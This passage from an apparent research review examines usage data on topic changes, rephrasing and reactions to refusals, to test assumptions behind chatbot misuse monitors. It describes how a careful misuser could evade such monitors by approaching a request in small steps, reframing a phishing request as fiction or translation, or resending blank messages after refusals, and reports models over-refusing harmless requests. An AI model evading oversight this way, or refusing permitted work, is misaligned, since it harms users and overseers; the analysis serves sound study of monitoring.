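In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find subject changes. They joined pieces of unrelated conversations, so they knew where the changes occurred, and asked ten models to mark them. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

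GPT-4o, the model that labeled WildChat, scored 0.70 on factual question-and-answer conversations and 0.62 on personal chat. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.97 and 0.76. Most models did worse when the change came later in the conversation. The WildChat study used a different labeling prompt, so these scores don't give an error margin for its 55% figure, but they are a good reason not to treat it as precise. Newer models would probably do better on the same test.

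Even a more capable model may count topic changes differently than a person would. *MP2D* (2024), a paper on generating conversations that change topic, reports that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 at detecting topic changes because it divided topics more finely. The measured rate of topic changes can therefore rise when researchers switch labeling models, even if users behave the same way.

Researchers can avoid labels by measuring the distance between text embeddings, the same kind of vectors that the drift score compares. They must then choose how far apart two texts have to be to count as different. Zhong and colleagues also had to choose a threshold for their topic model, which estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of several topics. They counted a shift when the probability of the opening topic fell by more than 5%. That threshold is low enough that it could include changes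 few readers would notice.

### New subjects in new conversations

When people start a new conversation, they usually bring a new type of task. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 2,032 WildChat users, identified by hashed IP address, who had at least ten conversations over at least 15 days. They reduced the opening message of each conversation to the task it stated, removing phrases such as "please" and "can you". They then compared each task with all the earlier ones from the same person, using the same distance measure as the drift score. A task counted as a new type if it was at least 0.125 away from the closest earlier one.

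The average number of types after *i* conversations closely followed a straight line:

types ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898.

After 20 conversations, a typical user had made about 14 types of request. Roughly two in three new conversations added a type, and this rate did not slow as people gained experience, although consecutive requests became somewhat more alike. The number of types still grew linearly when the researchers varied the threshold for counting a request as a new type from 0.075 to 0.175. The two-in-three figure is less certain, because a stricter threshold would produce fewer types. A type is also narrower than a subject, so two unrelated programming tasks might count as two types.

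A person may also split one task over several conversations for an innocent reason, though this could look like an attempt to separate requests that belong together. Huang and colleagues quote a user who advises others to start over after three to five replies because quality declines, and they found WildChat users who abandoned a conversation for a new one. One of their examples gives the advice some support. A model was asked to switch data analysis methods and carried over an unsuitable setting from its earlier code, but it produced correct code when the researchers removed its previous reply.

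### What subjects does a normal history include?

The subjects vary widely. In Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT data, practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, and creative ideas. Writing made up 28.1% and was mostly editing, translation and other work on text. Seeking information made up 21.3%, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. By mid-2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

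Within a year, writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages, and technical help fell from nearly 12% to 5%. A detector trained on the older mix to recognize normal use would have been out of date within months.

These are shares of all messages, so they don't reveal how many subjects each person covers. InVivoGPT does, because it follows individual accounts. Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the main topic of each conversation, grouped the descriptions into 40 topics, and calculated each donor's Shannon diversity:

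H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of a person's conversations on one topic. H is 0 for someone who uses ChatGPT for a single topic, and it rises as conversations spread more evenly over more topics.

Average topic entropy, a measure of how varied a user's topics are, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is like going from an even split between 2.7 topics to one between 5.5. The rise may partly reflect heavier use, since people who have more conversations each month tend to cover more topics. The topic labels are also imperfect. In a check of 50 conversations, GPT-4o's label matched the human annotators' decision 70% of the time.

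Sensitive subjects were a normal part of these histories. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounted for 5.7%. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations about health was 33% higher with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5, and the share about mental health was 19% higher, while programming's share was 52% lower. These are relative changes, so a rise from 6% to 8% of conversations would count as 33%. The comparison can't separate the effect of a better model from that of the passing months.

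The researchers read a sample of the health conversations and found questions about weight loss, skin care, medication doses and what symptoms might mean. Someone who intends no harm may therefore ask about a maximum safe dose between requests for help with a meal plan and a tax form. A detector that treats a change of subject as evidence of harmful intent would make that question look more suspicious than it is.

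### Requests that grow by small additions

Most messages after the first continue the same task. In ThoughtTrace, 57.0% of all user messages built on the previous request. That is about 76% of the messages after the first. These messages may be short, because users expect the chatbot to remember the earlier ones.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, measured how much of a request is missing from the user's last message. The study used two sets of English conversations with at least two user messages each. One was a private commercial collection of 670 conversations. The other was 7,463 conversations by 1,389 people from PRISM, a public dataset whose participants talked with chatbots about their values, controversial subjects or whatever they liked. Tannenbaum analyzed only the users' messages.

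The typical last message contained about 36% of the distinct words the user had written in the conversation, leaving out common words such as "the". This share is low because the last message is short compared with everything before it. A random selection of the user's words, as long as the last message, would contain almost the same share.

The better evidence comes from nine kinds of detail that can define a request, such as a budget, a place, a time, a required feature or a correction. Tannenbaum gives the example of an invented shopper who asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds that it must cost no more than $900 and support Linux, and finally rejects one option and asks which is better. The last message contains none of the requirements. The real conversations were searched, using simple rules, for words that signal each kind of detail.

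| | Commercial collection | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Last message lacks a kind of detail found earlier | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| Last message adds a kind not found earlier | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Last message contains every kind found in the conversation* | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| No single message contains every kind* | 32.2% | 24.9% |

*Only conversations with at least one detected detail.

The gap widens as conversations get longer. In the commercial collection, the last message lacked a kind of detail that an earlier message had included in 36.5% of conversations with two user messages and 72.2% of those with five or more. In PRISM, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Longer conversations may involve harder tasks, so length alone may not explain the increase.

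The rules match words rather than meaning, so they miss details that people phrase in unexpected ways and can't determine whether an earlier requirement still applies. Neither collection is a random sample of chatbot use, because the commercial one was selected for research and PRISM recruited its participants. Still, the two sources gave similar results despite being very different.

A detector that reads only the latest message therefore lacks part of the request in about half of these conversations. It can miss a harmful request, because "do the same for the second item on the list" looks harmless whatever the list contains. It can also flag a harmless one, such as when a user asks how much would be fatal after explaining that their dog has eaten chocolate.

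A monitor that reads the whole of a long conversation will take in many messages that are irrelevant to the current request. Sinha and colleagues also asked their models to list the earlier messages that were relevant at each change of subject, where the correct answer was always none. In the factual conversations, GPT-4o-mini wrongly listed at least one message at 45% of the changes, and in personal chat it did so at every change. For o3 the figures were 0.3% and 31%. A monitor with this fault could connect a user's crime novel to a later question about garden chemicals. The ten-message window in the ChatGPT study is a sensible compromise for labeling topics, but a monitor with the same window would miss a harmful purpose that the user had stated eleven messages earlier.

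### Is a change of subject a sign of hidden intent?

The chatbot often suggests the next step in a conversation, although Assumption 1 also implies that the user decides where it goes. In InVivoGPT conversations with more than one exchange, donors accepted such a suggestion, or supplied information the chatbot had asked for, in 18.3% of turns. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the dataset. In many of these turns, the donor only answered a clarifying question. But when a chatbot's suggestion leads to a new subject, a detector that reads only the user's messages would wrongly attribute the change to the user.

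In one invented conversation, a household question leads to dual-use questions, whose answers could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Someone asks how to remove limescale from a shower. Vinegar doesn't work, so the person adds bleach, notices a sharp smell, and asks what it is. The chatbot explains that the mixture releases chlorine gas, tells the person to leave the room and air it out, and mentions that armies once used the gas as a weapon. The person then asks how much would be dangerous in a small closed room, and finally how armies used it.

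The detectors described above would judge this conversation very differently:

- A classifier that saw only the question about the closed room would know neither which gas the person meant nor that there had been an accident.
- A comparison of each message with the previous one would probably find no change of subject, because every question follows from the last.
- A drift score would rise steadily, since chemical weapons are far from limescale.
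- A monitor with the full text would see a cleaning accident followed by curiosity. However, a person who wanted the same information for a bad reason could have invented the accident.

In this case, the distance between the first subject and the last reveals almost nothing about intent.

Abrupt changes of subject are also too common to be a useful warning sign. Suppose each user message after the first has a 17% chance of being completely new, the lowest of the three estimates, and these chances are independent. A conversation with six user messages would then have a 61% chance of at least one change. The real share is probably lower because changes cluster in some conversations, but a rule that flagged every change would still flag many harmless people.

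Such a rule would also most affect people who have long conversations. *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue* (Soni, Spillane and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 215 telephone calls between people and found more topic changes in the longer ones. The same probably holds for chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that, among Australian WildChat users, conversations about learning, advice and personal reflection tended to run longer than requests for a single piece of output. People looking for advice may therefore have more chances to trigger the rule than people who want one email rewritten.

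None of these studies compares ordinary users with misusers, so the assumption that abrupt changes of subject suggest misuse could still be partly right. It is doubtful, though, because a careful misuser can approach the real request in small steps without ever changing the subject abruptly, and a harmless person who uses one thread for everything will change it often. On this evidence, a change of subject alone is a poor reason to suspect anyone. A monitor could better use it as a rough marker of where one task ends and another begins, which would help it judge related requests together and unrelated ones separately.

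## How often do ordinary users rephrase, correct and retry?

Ordinary users often correct a chatbot or ask again for the same thing, but published rates range from about 4% to 92% of messages after the first, mainly because researchers count different things. A user who writes "Add the prices" may be complaining that the reply left something out or moving to the next step in a task that is going well. The rate of corrections and retries matters because Assumption 2 treats repeated attempts at one request as probing.

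### Five reactions to a reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for messages in which users react to the model's last reply without anyone asking them to. They sorted these reactions into five categories. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian lasagna recipe and gets one with beef. The user could react in any of these ways:

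- **Rephrasing:** "I'm looking for a lasagna with no meat in it."
- **Pointing out an error with a correction:** "No, beef isn't vegetarian. Use spinach."
- **Pointing out an error without a correction:** "That's wrong."
- **Asking for clarification,** usually about something the reply should have included: "How long does it bake?"
- **Praise,** if the second recipe is better: "Great, thanks!"

The researchers count every category except praise as negative. Clarification is borderline, since a user who asks for a recipe's baking time may be happy with the rest of the recipe.

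One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 (35%) contained at least one reaction. The 101 reactions included 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction, and 9 expressions of praise. Dropping the offensive conversations probably removed some attempts to get around a rule, so these figures mostly describe harmless use.

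A second person reread part of the sample, and the two annotators' agreement on which messages were reactions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.70. A value of 0.65 is respectable, but careful readers still disagreed about a fair number of messages.

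### What a close reading finds

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same categories but labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. The researchers later removed one LMSYS conversation because of a faulty label. Very high shares of the labeled messages contained feedback, counting the rare praise.

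| Position of the user's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS figures are too high to describe multi-turn conversations in general, because Liu and colleagues used only the one-third of conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. A rough correction is possible for second user messages, since every multi-turn conversation has one. If the second messages in the omitted conversations contained no feedback, as the original labels imply, the share with feedback falls from 58% to about 19% (43 of 223).

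The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but there were only 34 of them, and they were long. They averaged about 6.3 user messages, while Jin and colleagues' labels for WildChat messages imply an average of 3.7 in conversations with more than one exchange. The 86 messages in the last row come from at most 29 conversations, so a few persistent users could account for many of them.

Two of the researchers independently labeled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact category. GPT-4o-mini did much worse. With the team's improved prompt, it found only 36% of the feedback messages that people had found, and it was right about 61% of the messages it labeled as feedback.

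An automatic count can look accurate even when most of its individual labels are wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to label conversations they had already labeled by hand. It marked 134 reactions where the human reader had found 101, and only 58 of the 134 were correct. In 334,319 LMSYS conversations, it found feedback in 34.5%, almost exactly the share in the hand-labeled sample, because false alarms roughly made up for the reactions it missed. Such errors may be tolerable in a study of averages, but a misuse detector with the same weakness would attribute repeated attempts to the wrong people.

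### Why another study found feedback in only 13% of conversations

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *WildFeedback* that about 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations contain feedback signals. They used GPT-4o to check each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error. They found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). The 12.8% appears to be the sum of these two percentages, which would count conversations with both twice.

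In Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 conversations had feedback in the second message, so at least 88% contained feedback. Chance could not plausibly produce a share this high if the true share were 13%. The length of the conversations can't explain it either, because every multi-turn conversation has a second message.

The definition of feedback probably explains most of the gap. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as implicit feedback because it suggests that the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. A model labeling dissatisfaction would probably not count many requests this mild. The labeler matters too. GPT-4o agreed with people on dissatisfaction with a kappa of only 0.50, and GPT-4o-mini's poor results suggest that models fail to detect much of the feedback people notice. The higher figure is therefore closer to the share of conversations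 in which the user wanted more from a reply, and the lower one to the share in which the user sounded unhappy.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labeled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Jin and colleagues' labels for WildChat imply that users retried the same request with new guidance in 36% of messages after the first, and without new guidance in 7%.

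These last labels are broad. In one conversation, a user asked for 20 themes for a children's summer camp, then for 20 more that were creative, then for another 20. Jin and colleagues label the second message a new attempt with feedback and the third a new attempt without feedback, but the user may have liked the first list and wanted a longer one. In a clearer case, a user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay complained that the reply was too short.

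| Study | Sample | Labeled by | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34 WildChat conversations | People | Any feedback, including requests for missing detail | 92% of messages after the first |
| Liu and colleagues | 74 LMSYS conversations already known to contain feedback | People | The same | 72% of messages after the first |
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | Conversations with more than one exchange | GPT-4o | New attempts at the request, with or without guidance | 43% of messages after the first |
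| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-ups | gpt-oss-120b | Negative feedback | 17% of follow-ups |
| Jin and colleagues, ThoughtTrace | Paid participants, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | New attempts or revisions | 4% of messages after the first |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations | GPT-4o | Signs of dissatisfaction | 9% of conversations |

ThoughtTrace's 4% is the only figure in the table from recent models. Its participants used 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so they probably had fewer bad replies to correct than WildChat users did in 2023. But ThoughtTrace used a separate label for messages that extend or deepen the previous task, including many that the WildChat study would call new attempts. Its ten-minute tasks also left little time for repeated attempts. The true rate for today's chatbots could easily be several times higher than 4%.

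### Long conversations and failed tasks

A user who sends ten messages may be enjoying the conversation or struggling to get what they want. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students to report ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, explain what they had wanted, and judge how each conversation went. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated an unmet goal. They analyzed 194 conversations from 25 students.

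Of these conversations, 61.5% had at least one follow-up. Students reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up and 12.0% of those without one. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages (median 4), and successful ones averaged 3.12 (median 2). The difference remained when the researchers capped the counts at 10, 15 or 20 messages, so a few extremely long conversations did not cause it.

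These percentages mean that about 36 of the 45 failed conversations and about 83 of the successful ones included a follow-up. Failure was considerably more likely in conversations with a follow-up, but most of them still succeeded. The students chose which conversations to report, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so the rates may not match those in the students' full histories.

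Their notes help explain why failed conversations ran long. The most common problem, in 15 of the 45 failures, was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request. In another 10, repeated prompts didn't produce a usable result. One student complained that ChatGPT kept supplying new commands "instead of just tweaking the old ones".

Complaints still undercount failures, because many people give up without complaining. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, after removing adversarial and explicit ones. The model labeled 63% as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Often the user left or accepted a confident but wrong answer. Nearly two-thirds of these conversations had only one user message, but even in the longer ones, users gave no overt sign of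 a problem in half of the failures.

So only a minority of people who get a bad answer rephrase their request or correct the model. They may be more determined than the others, or know enough about the subject to notice the mistake. A detector that penalizes repeated attempts would be more likely to flag a user who checks the model's arithmetic than one who accepts it.

The speed of the service also affects how often people follow up. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied delays caused by congestion on a French government website for comparing chatbots. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. WildChat users were also less likely to continue after a reply sent during congestion. The effect is small, but it means a follow-up rate measured on a slow, free website may not apply to a faster product.

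### Coding conversations

Programmers have an unusually clear reason to go back to the model when their code doesn't run. In MonitrLLM, 80% of coding conversations had a follow-up, compared with 31% of brainstorming conversations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied a sample of 378 multi-turn coding conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They had first used a model to split conversations that covered several topics.

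The researchers diagrammed each conversation to show which earlier exchange each new one depended on. About 66% were linear, with each exchange building on the last. Another 16% were what the researchers call stars, in which several separate branches led from one starting point, and 19% were trees, in which branches had further branches.

Stars seem to come more often from users asking several different questions about one program than from users repeatedly rewording the same request. In conversations of up to four turns, stars made up 29% of those in which people asked for information but only 6% of those in which they asked the model to fix or improve code. Among longer conversations, almost none were stars and 61% were trees. A detector that looked for repeated returns to the same starting point would therefore flag many people who were only asking about different parts of their code.

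These users often had reason to correct the models. Zhang and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to judge whether each reply fully followed the user's instruction, and its ratings matched human checks more than 85% of the time. By this measure, the models failed to fully follow 52% of instructions, and 76% of conversations contained at least one such failure.

Asking again often didn't help. Of 207 requests to fix bugs, the models failed to follow 62%. Users questioned a reply 41 times, and the next reply fell short in 71% of those cases. The researchers also found 46 cases in which the model lost track of an instruction from an earlier turn, on average 2.65 turns after the user gave it. The user would then probably have to repeat the instruction, perhaps word for word.

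Coding agents are much more capable than those models, but their users still object often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts from developers who had agreed to record their work publicly. About 69% of the data came from Anthropic's Claude Code. A model labeled each prompt as a correction, a rejection of the agent's work, a report of a failure, or none of these.

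In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of these ways after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns, together about half of all turns. The rate was similar whether the agent wrote all the code or the developer wrote some of it. Sessions across the dataset averaged about 13 prompts, so at a typical rate, users would push back about six times in an average session.

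Most of these sessions still went fairly well. A model rated each one from 0 to 100 for success, and 87.5% scored at least 50. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details until they are right. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, so users often had to explain what they wanted after seeing the work. The developers were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and other programmers may object less.

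It is unclear whether better models will reduce this habit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found only 11 reactions, not counting praise, in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, although that sample contained 48 errors. This was less than half the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and they expected people to give more feedback as conversations with models became more natural. But *SWE-Together* (2026), which turned real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user, found that better-performing agents needed far fewer corrections. Both effects could be real, since a better agent makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but people may then give it harder tasks.

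### Exact resends and the regenerate button

Most identical prompts in public logs seem to come from programs or from different people, so counting them is not a reliable way to measure how often users resend a message. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" appears almost 1,000 times in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The study treated an opening message as automatic if it appeared more than three times, and also removed prompts built from templates, which reduced 777,000 English conversations to 295,000. The repetition rule is reasonable for cleaning data, but it would also remove a greeting that four different people had typed.

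WildChat also contains many repeated prompts that could be mistaken for retries. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template that appears in as many as 81,196 conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used the larger WildChat-4.8M, first removing exact duplicates and conversations that were also in the original release. It then filtered the remaining 1.02 million English conversations for frequently repeated seven-word sequences, which left only about 248,000. Counting the discarded conversations as human retries would greatly overestimate how often people try again.

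*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena also receives many identical and nearly identical prompts within the same month. The figures combine all visitors, so they don't show whether one person sent a well-known riddle five times or five people each sent it once.

The best figure for individuals comes from *MeanCache* (2024), a study of whether a service could reuse its answers to similar questions. Twenty regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, ran a program on their own computers that compared each query with the user's earlier ones. They had used ChatGPT for an average of 332 days and sent more than 27,000 queries in total. On average, 31% of a participant's queries were very similar to at least one of their earlier ones.

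The similar queries could be months apart, so this figure doesn't measure how often users retry. A professor who asks for help with a recommendation letter every few weeks would produce many matches without ever being dissatisfied. But the figure does show that a detector that compares prompts across a user's whole history is likely to pick up a lot of innocent repetition.

There appear to be no public figures on how often users regenerate answers. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labeled "Regenerate response", which requested another answer to the same prompt. *Academ-AI* (2024) found the label in 58 academic papers, whose authors had apparently copied it by accident along with ChatGPT's text. This is evidence that academics used ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure how often people pressed the button. Regenerating doesn't require a new message from the user, so a transcript that contains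 only the final version of a chat would miss these retries too.

### Repairing an answer or getting around a rule?

Rewording alone is weak evidence of misuse. About a third of the multi-turn LMSYS conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept contained some reaction to a reply. Even if every misuser's conversation contained one, such reactions would be only about three times as common among misusers as among others. A single flag in the example under Assumption 6 was equally strong evidence, and it left the probability of misuse below 1%.

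Waiting for more attempts before flagging someone would flag fewer people, but not necessarily the right ones. In WildChat, Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback. Someone who gets that far is very likely to be correcting the model, whatever the subject. The user who wanted camp themes would have triggered Corll's repetition rule by typing "give me 20 more" three more times.

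The reply just before the rewording is a better clue. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. Refusals were not noticeably more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. In MonitrLLM, only one of the 45 failures involved a refusal or a limit on what the model could do, and that student had wanted help inside Google Docs. A detector that counted only rewordings after a refusal would therefore ignore nearly all ordinary repairs, but it would still flag people whose harmless requests the model had refused by mistake.

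A monitor could also check whether the user's complaint was fair. If someone asked for 2,000 words and got 1,400, the shortfall is enough to explain why they demanded a longer essay. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can make many of these checks, at least for code, since its judgments usually matched people's. The monitor would need to read the replies as well as the prompts, and some complaints are about taste, which only the user can judge.

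People trying to fix an answer often change what they are asking for. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) analyzed 2,061 follow-ups from real logs and found that replacing one condition with another was among the most common actions, especially when people were clarifying their question. A user might ask for hotels in Rome under $150 and then, in nearly the same words, for hotels in Rome under $200.

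Someone trying to get around a rule has a reason to do the opposite, and keep the forbidden request but change the story around it. They might ask for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords, first as a security exercise, then as a scene in a novel, then as a translation. A comparison of shared phrases could easily miss this series and flag the search for hotels. The distinction makes sense, but none of these studies tested it on people known to misuse chatbots.

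Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence about hostile or harmful intent by comparing the toxicity scores of random user messages with those of messages whose replies drew negative or positive feedback. Messages that led to negative feedback were not significantly more toxic than random ones in WildChat, and only slightly more toxic in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In both datasets, messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than either of the other groups. When the researchers read examples, they found users who praised a model for answering an inappropriate request and encouraged it to continue. A detector that treated complaints as suspicious and praise as reassuring would misjudge those cases.

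Users often leave their reasons out of their messages. In an example from ThoughtTrace, a traveler asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The traveler wrote in a private note that the checklist felt generic and ignored the conference they were traveling for, but in the next message asked only for a structured breakdown. Jin and colleagues found that even leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation.

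A careful misuser could blend in by complaining in the same terms as everyone else. Models sometimes give a vague answer to a dangerous question instead of refusing it. Someone who wanted to make a poison could then reply "that's too general, give me the exact steps", which is also a normal reply from a student, a cook or a programmer. The number of attempts and the tone of the complaint are of little use here, so a monitor has to consider what the steps are for.

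## What do ordinary users do when a model refuses, and how common is hostile wording?

Refusals are uncommon in chatbot logs. In the most detailed study of what follows them, most users sent nothing more in that conversation, and those who continued usually asked for the same thing again. Swearing, insults and threats aimed at the model are even rarer, at roughly one message in 800 on a site that attracts people who like to provoke models. Persistence after a refusal and hostile wording have different causes, although Assumption 3 treats both as signs of bad intent. Using ready-made jailbreak prompts is different from both.

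### How often do models refuse?

Liu and colleagues grouped sampled replies by meaning and looked for groups of refusals. They estimated that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. Refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found many more refusals in the same two sources. The study used a language model to identify replies that declined the request for reasons of safety, policy or ability, and 9.5% of Vicuna-13B's replies were refusals. Vicuna-13B took part in nearly half of the LMSYS conversations, so its refusals alone would put the overall rate above Liu and colleagues' estimate. The two studies probably differ in what they count.

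In Kireyev's samples of general WildChat traffic, the refusal rate was 4.2% for GPT-4o in late 2024 and 1.9% for GPT-4.1-mini between April and July 2025. These figures depend heavily on which program identifies the refusals. A second program labeled 82% of the GPT-4o-mini refusals found by the first differently, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini often declines part of a request and helps with the rest.

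For newer models, the rate depends on the subject and the language:

- **Requests that sound dangerous:** *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on harmless prompts. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of those in XSTest, an older collection, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one.
- **Medicine:** In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of medical questions across nine languages, and GPT-4o refused 0.44%. GPT-4o refused none in English but 2.0% in Zulu.
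- **Biology:** *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18 of 100.

Counting stock refusal phrases is an unreliable way to measure how often a model refuses. In the tests that included XSTest, phrase counting gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who read the full replies put it at 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase counting gave too low a rate, 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

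Many refusals have nothing to do with safety. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat programming conversations in which users seemed to misunderstand what the chatbot could do. About 31% contained an explicit refusal, and some of the reasons the models gave were wrong. A user who insists that a chatbot can run code may therefore be either mistaken or right, even if the chatbot has refused.

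Even if refusals are rare, most regular users will eventually get one. If 2% of replies are refusals and they occur independently, someone who receives 100 replies has an 87% chance of getting at least one refusal.

### What do people do next?

Kireyev used a natural experiment to study how users react to refusals. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, GPT-4 Turbo received one request for a cartoon episode, word for word, in ten WildChat conversations. It refused nine times and complied once. Comparing such cases shows how much the refusal itself changes the chance that the user writes again.

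The analysis covers only English conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation scale. This threshold is low enough that an exam question about a facial nerve exceeded it. Still, the results describe only requests rated at least slightly risky and may not apply to refusals in general.

In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The reduction was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 and 7.6 points for GPT-4o in general traffic.

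These 13 samples contain about 22,000 conversations in which the model's first reply was a refusal. Users sent another message in 3,046 of them, or 14%. Many of the users who stopped would also have stopped if the model had answered.

| User's next message, if not blank | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same request again, reworded or refined | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak attempt or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
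| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint without a new attempt | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Of all refused conversations, about 7% continued with a retry or rewording and about 2% with a jailbreak attempt or other escalation. Among the people who continued, it was normal to retry or reword the request, and only a minority escalated.

These percentages don't show when someone who appeared to accept a refusal tried the same prompt again in a new chat, which seems to be common. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs of near-identical prompts came from the same hashed IP address.

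People can also retry without writing anything. After a refusal by GPT-3.5, 41% of the next messages were blank. A blank message prompted another reply, which in a spot check often contained what the model had just refused to give. A detector that looks for rewording or angry language would miss these retries.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations held on Claude's consumer website in April and May 2026. Anthropic's software summarized the conversations so that the researchers never read the originals. One group of users responded to refusals by claiming urgency or appealing to emotion or authority. Both manipulative users and people with real emergencies do this, such as a worried parent whose child has swallowed something.

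Disagreeing with the model often seems to be useful. When users challenged Claude's reasoning after any kind of problem, including errors and misunderstandings, the problem led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases. A model labeled these cases, which include much more than refusals.

### When the refusal is a mistake

People whose harmless requests are refused have good reason to try again, and explaining their purpose often works. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that this is for a marketing course.

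The team simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. For each request, they had a list of harmless facts that would help the user, about 18 on average, and counted how many the model supplied. Some simulated users explained their purpose, while others only objected, reworded the request or made neutral remarks such as "I see".

| Share of useful facts supplied | First reply | Whole conversation, no explanation | Whole conversation, with explanation |
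|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% |

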